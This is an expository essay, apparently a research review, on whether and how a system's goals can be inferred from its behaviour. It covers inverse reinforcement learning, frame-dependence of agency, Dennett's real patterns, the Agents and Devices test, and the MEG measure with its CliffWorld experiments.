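Observation and simplicity are not enough to identify a system's goal, so the observer has to add assumptions, such as a restriction on which goals count. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero, which gives no margin, but it doesn't establish that the chosen function is the true one. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG, rules out trivial goals because a goal scores only if it predicts actions better than chance.

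Armstrong and Mindermann think people can judge what others want because they share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that simple assumptions can be enough to identify a reasonable reward function. Observers still have to supply these assumptions themselves, because they can't learn them from the behaviour.

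Another option is to assume a particular pattern of mistakes. The usual choice is noisy rationality, in which better options are more likely but never certain. For the mouse:

P(toward cheese) = e^(βu₁) / (e^(βu₁) + e^(βu₀))

Here u₁ is the reward for getting the cheese, u₀ is the reward for missing it, and β is a positive number that measures how reliably the mouse chooses the better option. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, then β(u₁ − u₀) = ln 4, or about 1.39. This is positive, so the mouse must prefer cheese, which rules out the cheese-avoider. But the observer learns only the product, and can't work out from it how much the mouse cares about the cheese or how reliably it chooses.

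The formula can also give the wrong answer when mistakes are systematic. Suppose a mirror makes the cheese appear at the wrong end, so the mouse runs to the empty end every time. An observer who assumes mistakes are random and doesn't know about the mirror will conclude that the mouse dislikes cheese.

Economists interpret the same formula differently. They assume that people always choose the best option, and that the choices look random only because people know things the observer doesn't (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A mouse that turns away from the cheese in one run out of five may therefore be making mistakes, or it may be hearing a cat that the observer can't hear. Rawat and Rust still list the fact that multiple rewards can fit the same behaviour among the main challenges for both fields.

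The methods can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. For that purpose, any reward function that leads to good routes will do. A safety researcher needs to know which reward function is correct, because two that lead to the same behaviour in familiar situations may lead to different behaviour in new ones.

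### What chosen environments can reveal

Behaviour in several environments is more informative than behaviour in one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that if a system chooses noisily in a known way, an observer can identify its reward function by seeing it act under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough.

Amin and Singh instead assume that the agent chooses optimally, and they let the experimenter design the environments. The experimenter first compares states in pairs by letting the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other one. The agent's choice shows which state has at least as high a reward. One environment can hold many such pairs at once, so the experimenter can run a knockout tournament to find the best state, and another to find the worst.

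Next, the agent chooses in each remaining state s between staying there and taking a gamble, with probability α of landing in the worst state and 1 − α of landing in the best. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent, which gives the reward for that state:

R(s) = αR_min + (1 − α)R_max

If a mouse values seeds as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of cheese and a 30% chance of an empty compartment, then seeds are worth 0.7 to it on a scale where the empty compartment is 0 and cheese is 1. Each experiment halves the range of possible values for all the states at once.

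Amin and Singh prove that this procedure recovers the reward for each of d states to within an error ε, apart from the harmless choice of scale and starting point. The number of experiments grows in proportion to log(d/ε). For 100 states and an error of 0.001, about two dozen experiments are enough.

The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in every new environment, that its reward function stays the same and isn't constant, and that the experimenter sees its full policy and can make any action lead anywhere. Amin and Singh call that much control over actions unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, each chosen to be as informative as possible, the largest error in any square's inferred reward averaged 0.27. With randomly generated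 mazes it was 0.97 at best, and no method that used a single maze got it below 5. They could calculate these errors because they had set the rewards.

Arghal and colleagues doubt that such assumptions hold for language model agents, and one of their experiments supports this. They placed a key in the maze but no door for it to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. The model may have a slight preference for keys, or its only goal may be to reach the marked square and it wrongly treats the key as a step on the way. An observer who assumes optimal behaviour has to conclude that the model prefers keys, because the assumption rules out mistakes.

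The optimality assumption also rules out the cheese-avoider. A cheese-avoider tested by Amin and Singh's experimenter would choose cheese in every comparison, so the procedure would assign cheese the highest reward.

### When the system's picture of the world is unknown

An agent may also understand its environment differently from the observer. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, isolate this problem by assuming that the observer already knows what utility the system maximises. They also assume that the system's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has seen it. They then ask whether the observer can predict what the system will do in a new environment.

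Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to maximise the share of patients who end up healthy. Results depend partly on blood pressure, which is either Z = 0 or Z = 1. There are five equally common types of patient, though nobody can see who belongs to which:

| Type | Blood pressure | Healthy after treatment 0 | Healthy after treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
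| 1 | Z = 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Z = 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Z = 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Z = 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Z = 0 | No | No |

Now suppose that all patients also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but nobody has seen how the other three types respond to treatment when Z is 1. In one model of the world that fits all the data, treatment 1 now works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In another, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The AI may have learned either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

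The observer can still put limits on the AI's beliefs. Among patients who already have Z = 1, treatment 1 works for two of the five types and treatment 0 for one, an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 as a share of all patients. The three types with Z = 0 make up the remaining 0.6, and in the worst case treatment 0 works for all of them and treatment 1 for none:

lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 = 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

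In the best case the advantage is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since the range from −0.4 to 0.8 includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment. In a simple case like this, the observer could rule one out only if the advantage among patients already seen with Z = 1 were larger than the share never seen in that condition. Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact, so no analysis of the same data could narrow them.

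Observing the system in several environments can narrow the range of possible decisions. But if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed and the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can never tell from behaviour whether a system believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a patient from a different group would have done equally well.

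They then drop the assumption that the observer knows the goal. Suppose the medical AI has learned its own idea of health, which counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients that the official measure counts as healthy. The lower limit for treatment 1's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. With no assumption about how the two ideas relate, it falls to −1, the lowest value possible, and the observer learns nothing from the behaviour about what the system will prefer in the new environment.

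*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers a system's model of the world from its estimates of how much reward each action will bring, provided that the system was trained on a rich enough set of known goals. Amin and Singh's experimenter does the reverse, using knowledge of how the system understands its environment to learn about its goal. With a language model, the observer may know neither the goals nor how the system understands its environment.

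### Whether there is a goal at all

Most of this work is about which goal a system has, but the zero reward function also raises the question of whether it has one. A mouse that doesn't care where it ends up may do anything, including run to the cheese every time. Amin and Singh point out that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise such a mouse would have to misjudge some mice that do want cheese. They therefore require their algorithm to be right only when the reward function isn't constant, so their theorem assumes that the system has a goal.

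An observer who assumes noisy rationality can infer from random choices that a mouse has no goal, because a mouse with equal rewards in both directions would choose at random. But this works only if systems without goals behave randomly. Some behave regularly, such as a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees or a mouse that follows a routine.

Strength and ability remain uncertain too, since even the competent cheese-seeker and the incompetent cheese-avoider make identical moves.

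An experimenter can make the routine a less attractive description by building more mazes. Each new maze adds an instruction to the routine, while "the mouse wants the cheese" stays the same and often predicts the next run correctly. Most people would eventually drop the routine because the other description is more useful, even though a long enough routine would still fit every run. Usefulness is also Dennett's reason for attributing goals to anything.

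## Is goal-directedness a property of the system or of how it is described?

If usefulness is the only reason to attribute goals to a system, then whether it has a goal may depend partly on the observer, because a description that is useful to one observer may not be useful to another. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues defend a strong version of this view. They argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes before measuring. They define agency roughly as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, so their argument also covers goal-directedness.

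### Four choices

Abel and colleagues divide Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four parts: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that checking any of these requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

An observer could draw the boundary of a thermostat system around the box on the wall, around the box and the boiler, or around both of these and the person who sets the dial. Only the last of these systems chooses its own target temperature.

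Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, examined what changes in reinforcement learning when the boundary between agent and environment is moved. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it, and an engineer can count this step as part of the agent or part of the environment. In Jiang's smallest example, a program has only one possible action, which earns a reward of 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B. The situations are equally common, but a processing step makes them look the same to the program, so it always predicts 0.5. If that step belongs to the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward, and the prediction is correct. If it belongs to the agent, there are two situations and the prediction is wrong in both. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 when the step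 is counted as part of the environment, but only −0.5 when it is counted as part of the agent, although the program behaves identically and earns the same rewards in both cases.

To decide whether a thermostat is the source of its actions, an observer needs a causal model. If the model contains only the room temperature and the boiler, cold air seems to switch on the heating. If it also contains the thermostat's setting, changing the setting changes when the heating comes on, so the thermostat looks more like a source of action. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm for finding agents in causal models also depends on the modeller's choices. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it finds an agent in a model of a mouse if the modeller labels some variables as "mechanisms", which set how the other variables behave, but finds none in essentially the same model without those labels. They avoided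 this problem by defining MEG on ordinary causal models, though the modeller still has to choose the variables.

The observer also needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones, since even a broken thermostat's behavior fits some goal. Abel and colleagues count Dennett's test of usefulness and the assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning, such as a preference for simple reward functions, as such principles.

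A thermostat turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one. An observer can describe this as adapting, because the behaviour changes, or as following one fixed rule. Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

Abel and colleagues call their argument "purely philosophical" and leave a formal proof and a rigorous definition of a reference frame to later work. Some of their supporting claims are also weaker than their conclusion might suggest. For instance, they claim only that two plausible choices of causal variables give opposite answers in some cases. A measurement can require a reference frame and still give the same result in every frame. For example, an adult human probably counts as an agent under any plausible set of choices, and a lectern probably doesn't count as one under any.

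One could also object that moving the boundary replaces one system with another. The box on the wall is a different system from the whole household, so it would be unsurprising if only the household set its own goals. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may be special in this way, but reply that their case also rests on the other three parts. They call the choices arbitrary, but also ask which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, and if some are, the choice is not entirely arbitrary.

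### What a score describes

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion by asking what justifies the measures. Behavioural measures such as MEG draw on Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, which they call instrumentalism, several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They argue that a researcher who accepts this can't also claim that the score tracks a goal inside the system, because that claim assumes goals are inner states that cause behaviour, and instrumentalism was supposed to avoid that assumption. A score therefore measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

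This is a good argument against anyone who defends a measure by its predictive success and then claims to have found a model's real goal. It has less force against researchers who believe from the start that goals are inner causes, as Davidson did, though they then have to find those causes. The score is still a matter of fact, because once two laboratories agree on the causal model and the utility function, the mouse's behavior determines how well "it wants the cheese" predicts its turns.

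Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions clearly. They propose studying AI systems in realistic simulations, where observers could look for features such as persistence without attributing mental states. But the observers would have to decide what counts as persistence and over what period, so they would need a frame too.

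How a system is described can also matter outside the laboratory. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) draws on anthropology and sociology to argue that agency is a status that emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer and the legal context. The paper notes that there may be an incentive to convince the public that AI models are agents, since this can shift blame from companies to their models.

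### Mistakes in biology

Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence because it makes agency a property of perspective. That consequence is a drawback, but it doesn't show that the view is false, and Abel and colleagues would presumably accept the consequence.

*Mistakes in action* (2025), by a group of biologists and philosophers, develops a fuller alternative that treats goal-directedness as a phenomenon people can describe before anyone explains it. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues argue that researchers must establish what needs explaining before they can evaluate an explanation. They also worry that a definition with an explanation built into it could settle scientific questions in advance. For example, a genetic programme directs the song in some bird species, while birds of other species learn theirs. A definition that required a genetic programme would exclude learned songs before anyone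 had studied them.

One of Hill and colleagues' main examples is blood clotting, which involves no beliefs or desires. Its goal is to prevent life-threatening blood loss, but platelets, the blood cells that help start a clot, can't detect an injury directly. They respond to what Hill and colleagues call a marker, a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that platelets reliably meet when a blood vessel is injured. A fatty deposit in an artery can carry the same marker without any injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery. Hill and colleagues call this a mistake, and hold that the difference between correct and mistaken clotting is real and can be studied scientifically. A purely physical description would miss the difference, because a large change to the marker might not affect how well clotting works, while a small one might affect it greatly.

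A defender of frame-dependence could answer that the clot is a mistake only relative to the goal of preventing blood loss, and is a success relative to the goal of clotting wherever the marker appears. The obvious reply is that a blocked artery can kill the patient, however anyone describes it. Barandiaran and Rama develop this reply into a general account in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, where they derive an organism's norms from the way it maintains itself. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly defines goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining system to preserve, recover or create the conditions it needs to continue.

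These accounts offer a principled way to choose a frame for a mouse, but they don't help much with machines. *A Matter of Time* contrasts organisms with machines, whose goals an outside observer usually specifies in advance. A thermostat that lets the room freeze isn't doing what its owner wants, but it may be undamaged. Similarly, a language model isn't damaged if it never reaches the marked square in its maze. On these accounts, the model either has no goals or has goals that depend on the people who use it.

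Rajcic and Søgaard cite Hill and colleagues with approval, and also want to treat goal-directedness as a phenomenon that comes before its role in explanation. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, since Hill and colleagues regard the norms involved as observable and testable.

### Patterns that are really there

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) takes a position between these views. He considers black-and-white pictures made of 900 dots, each of which takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If a picture shows regular black bars with a few stray dots, sending a rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description. The bars would still be there even for an observer with different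 senses who might not notice them.

The same test works for the mouse. Suppose the cheese is on a random side in each of 1,000 runs, and the recipient of the message already knows which side. Listing the mouse's turns one by one takes 1,000 bits. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the sender can transmit "toward the cheese" and an efficiently coded list of exceptions, which takes about

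1,000 × [0.8 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2)] ≈ 722 bits

For a mouse that chooses by coin toss, this method saves nothing. The observer's attitude to the mouse makes no difference to either result.

However, the shorter description needn't mention a goal. "Left if the cheese is on the left, right if it is on the right" is just as short. Describing a system by its goal has a clearer advantage when the system is complicated. Dennett's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer in it out of trillions of cells. An observer who realised it was playing chess could predict what it would do next by looking for a good move, instead of calculating the state of every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps.

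The same data can also contain several real patterns. Dennett imagines two observers who interpret a woman's beliefs and desires differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run and dismiss their failures as noise, yet they sometimes disagree about important matters, including whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes her real beliefs, in which case the observer can choose. He doesn't accept every interpretation, though. No one has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see, and some interpretations survive only with absurd excuses.

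Such a disagreement about a language model could be dangerous if it concerned a rare situation in which the model could do serious harm. Dennett accepts that enough physical detail could let us predict what Ella will do, but says this would usually take far too much computation. A model is easier to inspect than a brain, so the computation may be worthwhile for developers.

Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's account is and proposes a stricter criterion. If a physical system really contains a pattern, a short program should be able to translate the system's states into that pattern. This criterion would presumably rule out interpreting a rock's vibrations as a game of chess, because the translation would need a separate entry for almost every move.

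A physicist's account also combines description and fact. Rovelli (2020) argues in *Agency in Physics* that calling something an agent means ignoring some of the physical causes of what it does. A physicist who only cares about the gas being compressed can treat a person pushing a piston and wind pushing air down a mountain as equally good agents. But choosing between N alternatives produces log₂ N bits of information, which Rovelli argues requires an increase in entropy. In his model, this requires a temperature difference between the agent and the world. The model is simple enough that a warm object that occasionally passes heat to one of several cooler ones counts as choosing between them. Such an object has no apparent goal, so the thermodynamic condition can't identify goal-directed systems.

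### Is agency like velocity?

Velocity is relative to a frame, but it is still real and measurable. If a train travels at 20 metres per second and a passenger walks toward the front at 1 metre per second, the passenger moves at 1 metre per second relative to the seats and 21 relative to the track. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert between the two. Observers on the train and beside the track also agree on how fast two passengers approach each other. If agency had a similar conversion rule, researchers could report a score with its frame, and others could convert it to their own frames.

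Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature with different numbers. Dennett rejected the analogy because Brown and Jones make different predictions about Ella, whereas switching temperature scales never changes a weather forecast. There may also be no way to translate one interpretation into the other.

Some choices allow a conversion, such as the choice of scale for a utility function. Jiang also shows how to prove performance guarantees that hold wherever an engineer draws the boundary between agent and environment.

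Changing the candidate goal is harder than converting the passenger's velocity, because it can require new observations. Suppose one observer scores a mouse on how reliably it goes toward cheese, and another scores it on how reliably it goes toward yellow things. If the cheese is always the only yellow thing in sight, the scores are equal. Otherwise, nobody can calculate the yellow score from the cheese score, and someone has to watch the mouse again.

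Theoretical computer science has an example of each outcome. The length of the shortest program that outputs an object x depends on the programming language, but changing from language U to language V makes only a limited difference:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The constant c depends on the two languages but not on x, so this works as a rough conversion rule. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that nothing similar protects a well-known measure of how well a system can achieve goals:

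Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in environment ν, and w(ν) is the weight given to that environment. The sum covers all computable environments, and simpler ones get more weight. Simplicity depends on the programming language, so changing the language changes the weights. Leike and Hutter construct weights that heavily favour an environment that seems normal while the system follows a particular policy, but gives no more reward once the system deviates. With suitable weights, any computable policy can score close to the maximum. AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the highest possible score under its own weights, can score close to the minimum under different weights.

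The languages behind these results are contrived. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls them unnatural and considers excluding them by requiring a short translation into some reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference language. The results show that the score from an exact formula can depend almost entirely on the choice of language, which looks like a technicality. But they concern ability rather than goal-directedness, and they don't show that the frames researchers use give wildly different scores.

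Without a conversion rule, researchers can still agree on a frame of reference. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent in a way that requires researchers to specify this frame, including what counts as outside the system, which states to distinguish and how far ahead to look. They can compare systems only if these choices match. In Arghal and colleagues' maze, for example, one team might count the program that carries out the language model's moves as part of the system, while another counts it as part of the environment. Their scores might not be comparable even if both teams measured correctly.

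Researchers don't need to agree on how to describe a model's goals to report what it did. If another team repeated Arghal and colleagues' experiment with the useless key, the model should pick up the key about as often as it did in the original, whatever goal the team attributed to the model.

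## Can goal-directedness be scored by how well a goal predicts behaviour?

Researchers who agree on a frame can turn Dennett's test of usefulness into a calculation. They record what a system did and compare how well a goal predicts it with how well a rival description does. The score depends heavily on which rival they choose. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goals with mechanical rules, while MEG, a measure from MacDermott and colleagues, compares them with chance.

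### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when the observer describes it by a rule turning inputs into outputs, and an agent when the observer describes it by what it optimises. Anything can be described either way, but the two descriptions aren't always equally good. Newton's laws explain why a stone follows a parabola, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. For a thermostat, the rule and the goal are about equally short. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contains a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

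To compare the descriptions, the observer records a system's actions y and the observations x it received, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

M_g is the probability of those actions averaged over every agent the observer considers possible, and M_d is the same average for devices. Each average is weighted by how plausible each candidate was before the observer saw any behaviour. Agents as a group and devices as a group each have a prior probability of ½, so these two priors cancel.

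The agents don't have to be perfect. Each one picks a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose there are four possible moves at each step and always exactly one best move. If T⁺ of a system's T moves were the best ones for goal u, the probability of its actions is

π_u(y | x) = (1/3)^(T − T⁺) / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)]

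where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ moves out of T. For ten moves that are all best, this comes to 1/11. A system that moved at random would produce the same ten moves about once in a million attempts, so even a short run of good moves is strong evidence against chance.

Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small walled grid with four coloured balloons. They allowed four goals, one per balloon, with equal prior weights. A device's next move depends on its last move and what is directly ahead (a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons). That makes 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible rules, before allowing for occasional mistakes.

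The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the triangle's moves. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 means one description made the moves about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
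| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed course to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.9 makes the moves almost a thousand times as likely under the agent description as under the device description, so the probability that it is an agent is about 0.999. The slow trip to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to get there.

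These results match what most people would say about the six paths, but they depend on what the observer put on each list. The path that changes course is classified as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues used a version of the calculation in which agents occasionally switch goals. Without switching, its agent score is 92.1, much worse than its device score of 64.5. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that someone might say the triangle that turns at walls wants to avoid them, but avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals in the calculation.

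On the random path, giving each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 at every move would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than either description. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it compares only those two descriptions. A high probability of being a device can therefore mean that both descriptions predict the path poorly and the agent description does slightly worse.

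Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability and acknowledge that it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge. They also suggest comparing it with human judgements. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that the method was tested only in small gridworlds.

### How much weight should each goal get?

A list of four balloons allows few strange goals, but a realistic list would have to be much longer, and for any policy there is a reward function that fits it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar result for deterministic policies when the observer can choose the system's beliefs as well as its goal. They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and cite *Agents and Devices* as an approach that would have to overcome it.

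An observer who uses Bayes' rule can respond by giving contrived goals very little prior weight, but choosing the weights is difficult. McGregor and colleagues doubt that attributing such goals would often help to explain a real system, and they list the inability to rank attributions as a limitation of their framework.

Orseau and colleagues consider giving each device a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. This follows Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, but it favours devices in the long run. The list of all programs includes one that takes a goal and plans how to reach it, and the observer can count that program as a device too. If the planner is c bits long, then

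M_d(y | x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_g(y | x)

so the odds in favour of an agent can never be better than 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches. The value of c depends on the programming language.

Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider a prior that penalises programs for taking a long time to run. Planning is slow, so describing a planner as a device incurs a large penalty. But the time an agent description spends planning isn't penalised, which gives it an unfair advantage, and they warn that everything may look like an agent. They suggest correcting for this by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. The theory gives no reason to choose that factor, which could easily decide whether a borderline case like the thermostat counts as an agent.

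Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a related score that uses program length directly. As Xu and Rivera present it, a goal's score is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well at the goal as the system does, minus the complexity of the goal. The system's score is the highest score of any goal. "Win at Go" would score well, since the goal is short and even the simplest strong player may be complicated. A goal of doing exactly what the system does would score about zero, because it takes as long to write down as the policy itself. But calculating the system's score requires searching over all utility functions and all universal computers.

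### How MEG works

MacDermott and colleagues replace the list of devices with a much simpler alternative, an actor that chooses uniformly at random. They still have to say what behaviour a goal predicts. The goal alone doesn't determine this, because a system may pursue it well or badly.

The method starts with a choice of decision variable and target variable. For the mouse, the decision is the direction it takes and the target is whether it gets the cheese. With rewards of ±1, the mouse's expected utility can be anything from −1 to +1, depending on its policy.

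Many policies may reach the same level. A mouse with an expected utility of 0.6 might go toward the cheese 80% of the time on either side. Or it might always do so when the cheese is on the left, and only 60% of the time when it is on the right. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random policy that reaches it, meaning the one with the highest entropy:

H(π) = −E_π[ln π(D | S)]

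D is the mouse's direction, S is the side where the cheese is, and E_π is the average under policy π. The even-handed policy represents this level of success because it has the higher entropy, 0.50 compared with 0.34 for the lopsided one. The lopsided policy favours the left, which wanting cheese doesn't explain. For the same reason, a coin toss represents an expected utility of 0, even though a mouse that always goes left would get the cheese just as often.

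These policies have the same form as the noisily rational policies in inverse reinforcement learning, with one value of β for each level of utility. Here β can also be zero, so that the mouse picks its direction by coin toss, or negative, so that it tends to go the wrong way. The policies cover every degree of competence, so the goal hypothesis doesn't require the mouse to be a perfect optimiser.

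The last step is to find which of these policies best predicts what the mouse does and subtract how well chance predicts it:

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[Σ (ln π*(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|D|))]

Here π* ranges over the most random policies for the utility function U, Pa_D stands for whatever the decision depends on, |D| is the number of options, and the sum covers all of the system's decisions. For a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor is the policy that does the same:

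0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69

MEG ≈ −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

For a mouse that never misses, the best prediction always assigns probability 1 to the mouse's actual choice. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A score of 0.19 is about 0.28 bits per run, the same saving as in Dennett's sense of a pattern, where a message about 1,000 runs shrank from 1,000 bits to 722.

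The same calculation gives the scores for other mice:

| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score is far from proportional to success. A mouse that is right 80% of the time gets only about 28% of the maximum.

### What MacDermott and colleagues prove

Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. The most random policy that reaches a given level of utility on the old scale is also the most random one that reaches the corresponding level on the new scale, so the set of predictors is the same. This invariance is why MEG considers every level of utility. If researchers instead put a utility function into the noisy-rationality formula with β fixed at 1, a mouse that never misses the cheese would have a predictive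 accuracy of −0.13 with rewards of ±1 and −0.018 with rewards of ±2, so a change of units alone would make it seem more goal-directed.

MEG also can't be negative, because random guessing is always among the predictors, and it can't exceed the sum of ln|D| over all decisions, because no prediction can be better than certain. A system reaches this upper limit if its policy is the single best or single worst one for the goal. The limit is about 6.9 for ten choices between two options and rises with the number of choices, so longer tasks can produce higher scores. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a longer task gives more chances to collect that evidence.

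If a system's decisions can't affect the target, its score is zero. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the only predictor in the set is the random one, which is also the baseline for the score.

Another theorem concerns intermediate goals. Suppose the mouse's choices affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese. Then its score for the cheese must be at least as high as its score for hunger, when MEG is computed over every possible utility function for each. The proof gives each cheese outcome the average utility of the hunger that follows from it, so a goal about cheese can produce any prediction that a goal about hunger can. This helps safety research because a system that aims at something next week will, under the same kind of condition, also seem to aim at something tomorrow. But it also means we can't tell from a high score whether the system wants tomorrow's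 result for its own sake.

### Walking beside a cliff

Researchers often don't know which goal to test. In that case, MEG is the highest score over a set of utility functions. This is easy to find for the mouse, because there are only three meaningfully different kinds of utility function over the cheese: the mouse prefers to get it, prefers not to, or is indifferent. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust the network and β together until the predictions stop improving.

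They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach a goal in the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent one square further up than its move would have taken it. The goal is worth +10, the cliff squares −10 and all other squares −1.

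In one experiment, they enlarged the goal region from one square to four and measured an optimal policy each time:

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls by half overall, although it rises slightly at the last step. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is easier to reach, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. All four policies are optimal, so the decline is not evidence that the agent is trying less hard.

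When the goal is unknown, the score hardly changes. The optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, even when other squares would also count, so a utility function that rewards only the nearest ones predicts the policy better than the true reward does. With one goal square, the unknown-goal score should be at least 37.8 if the network can represent the true reward. It is 34.3, which fits MacDermott and colleagues' warning that the search may miss the best utility function and give only a lower bound.

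This experiment is a rare case in which we know what reward a policy was optimal for. With four goal squares, a narrower goal scores nearly twice as high as the true reward. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone could distinguish a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a more detailed version of it, such as winning by a certain margin. MEG will tend to give the detailed version a higher score whenever the system's behaviour happens to satisfy it. The narrower goal may give the best predictions in the original grid, but the true reward would probably give better ones if the nearest squares were blocked.

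The other experiment made the policy act at random some of the time:

| Share of random actions | MEG for the true reward | MEG with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

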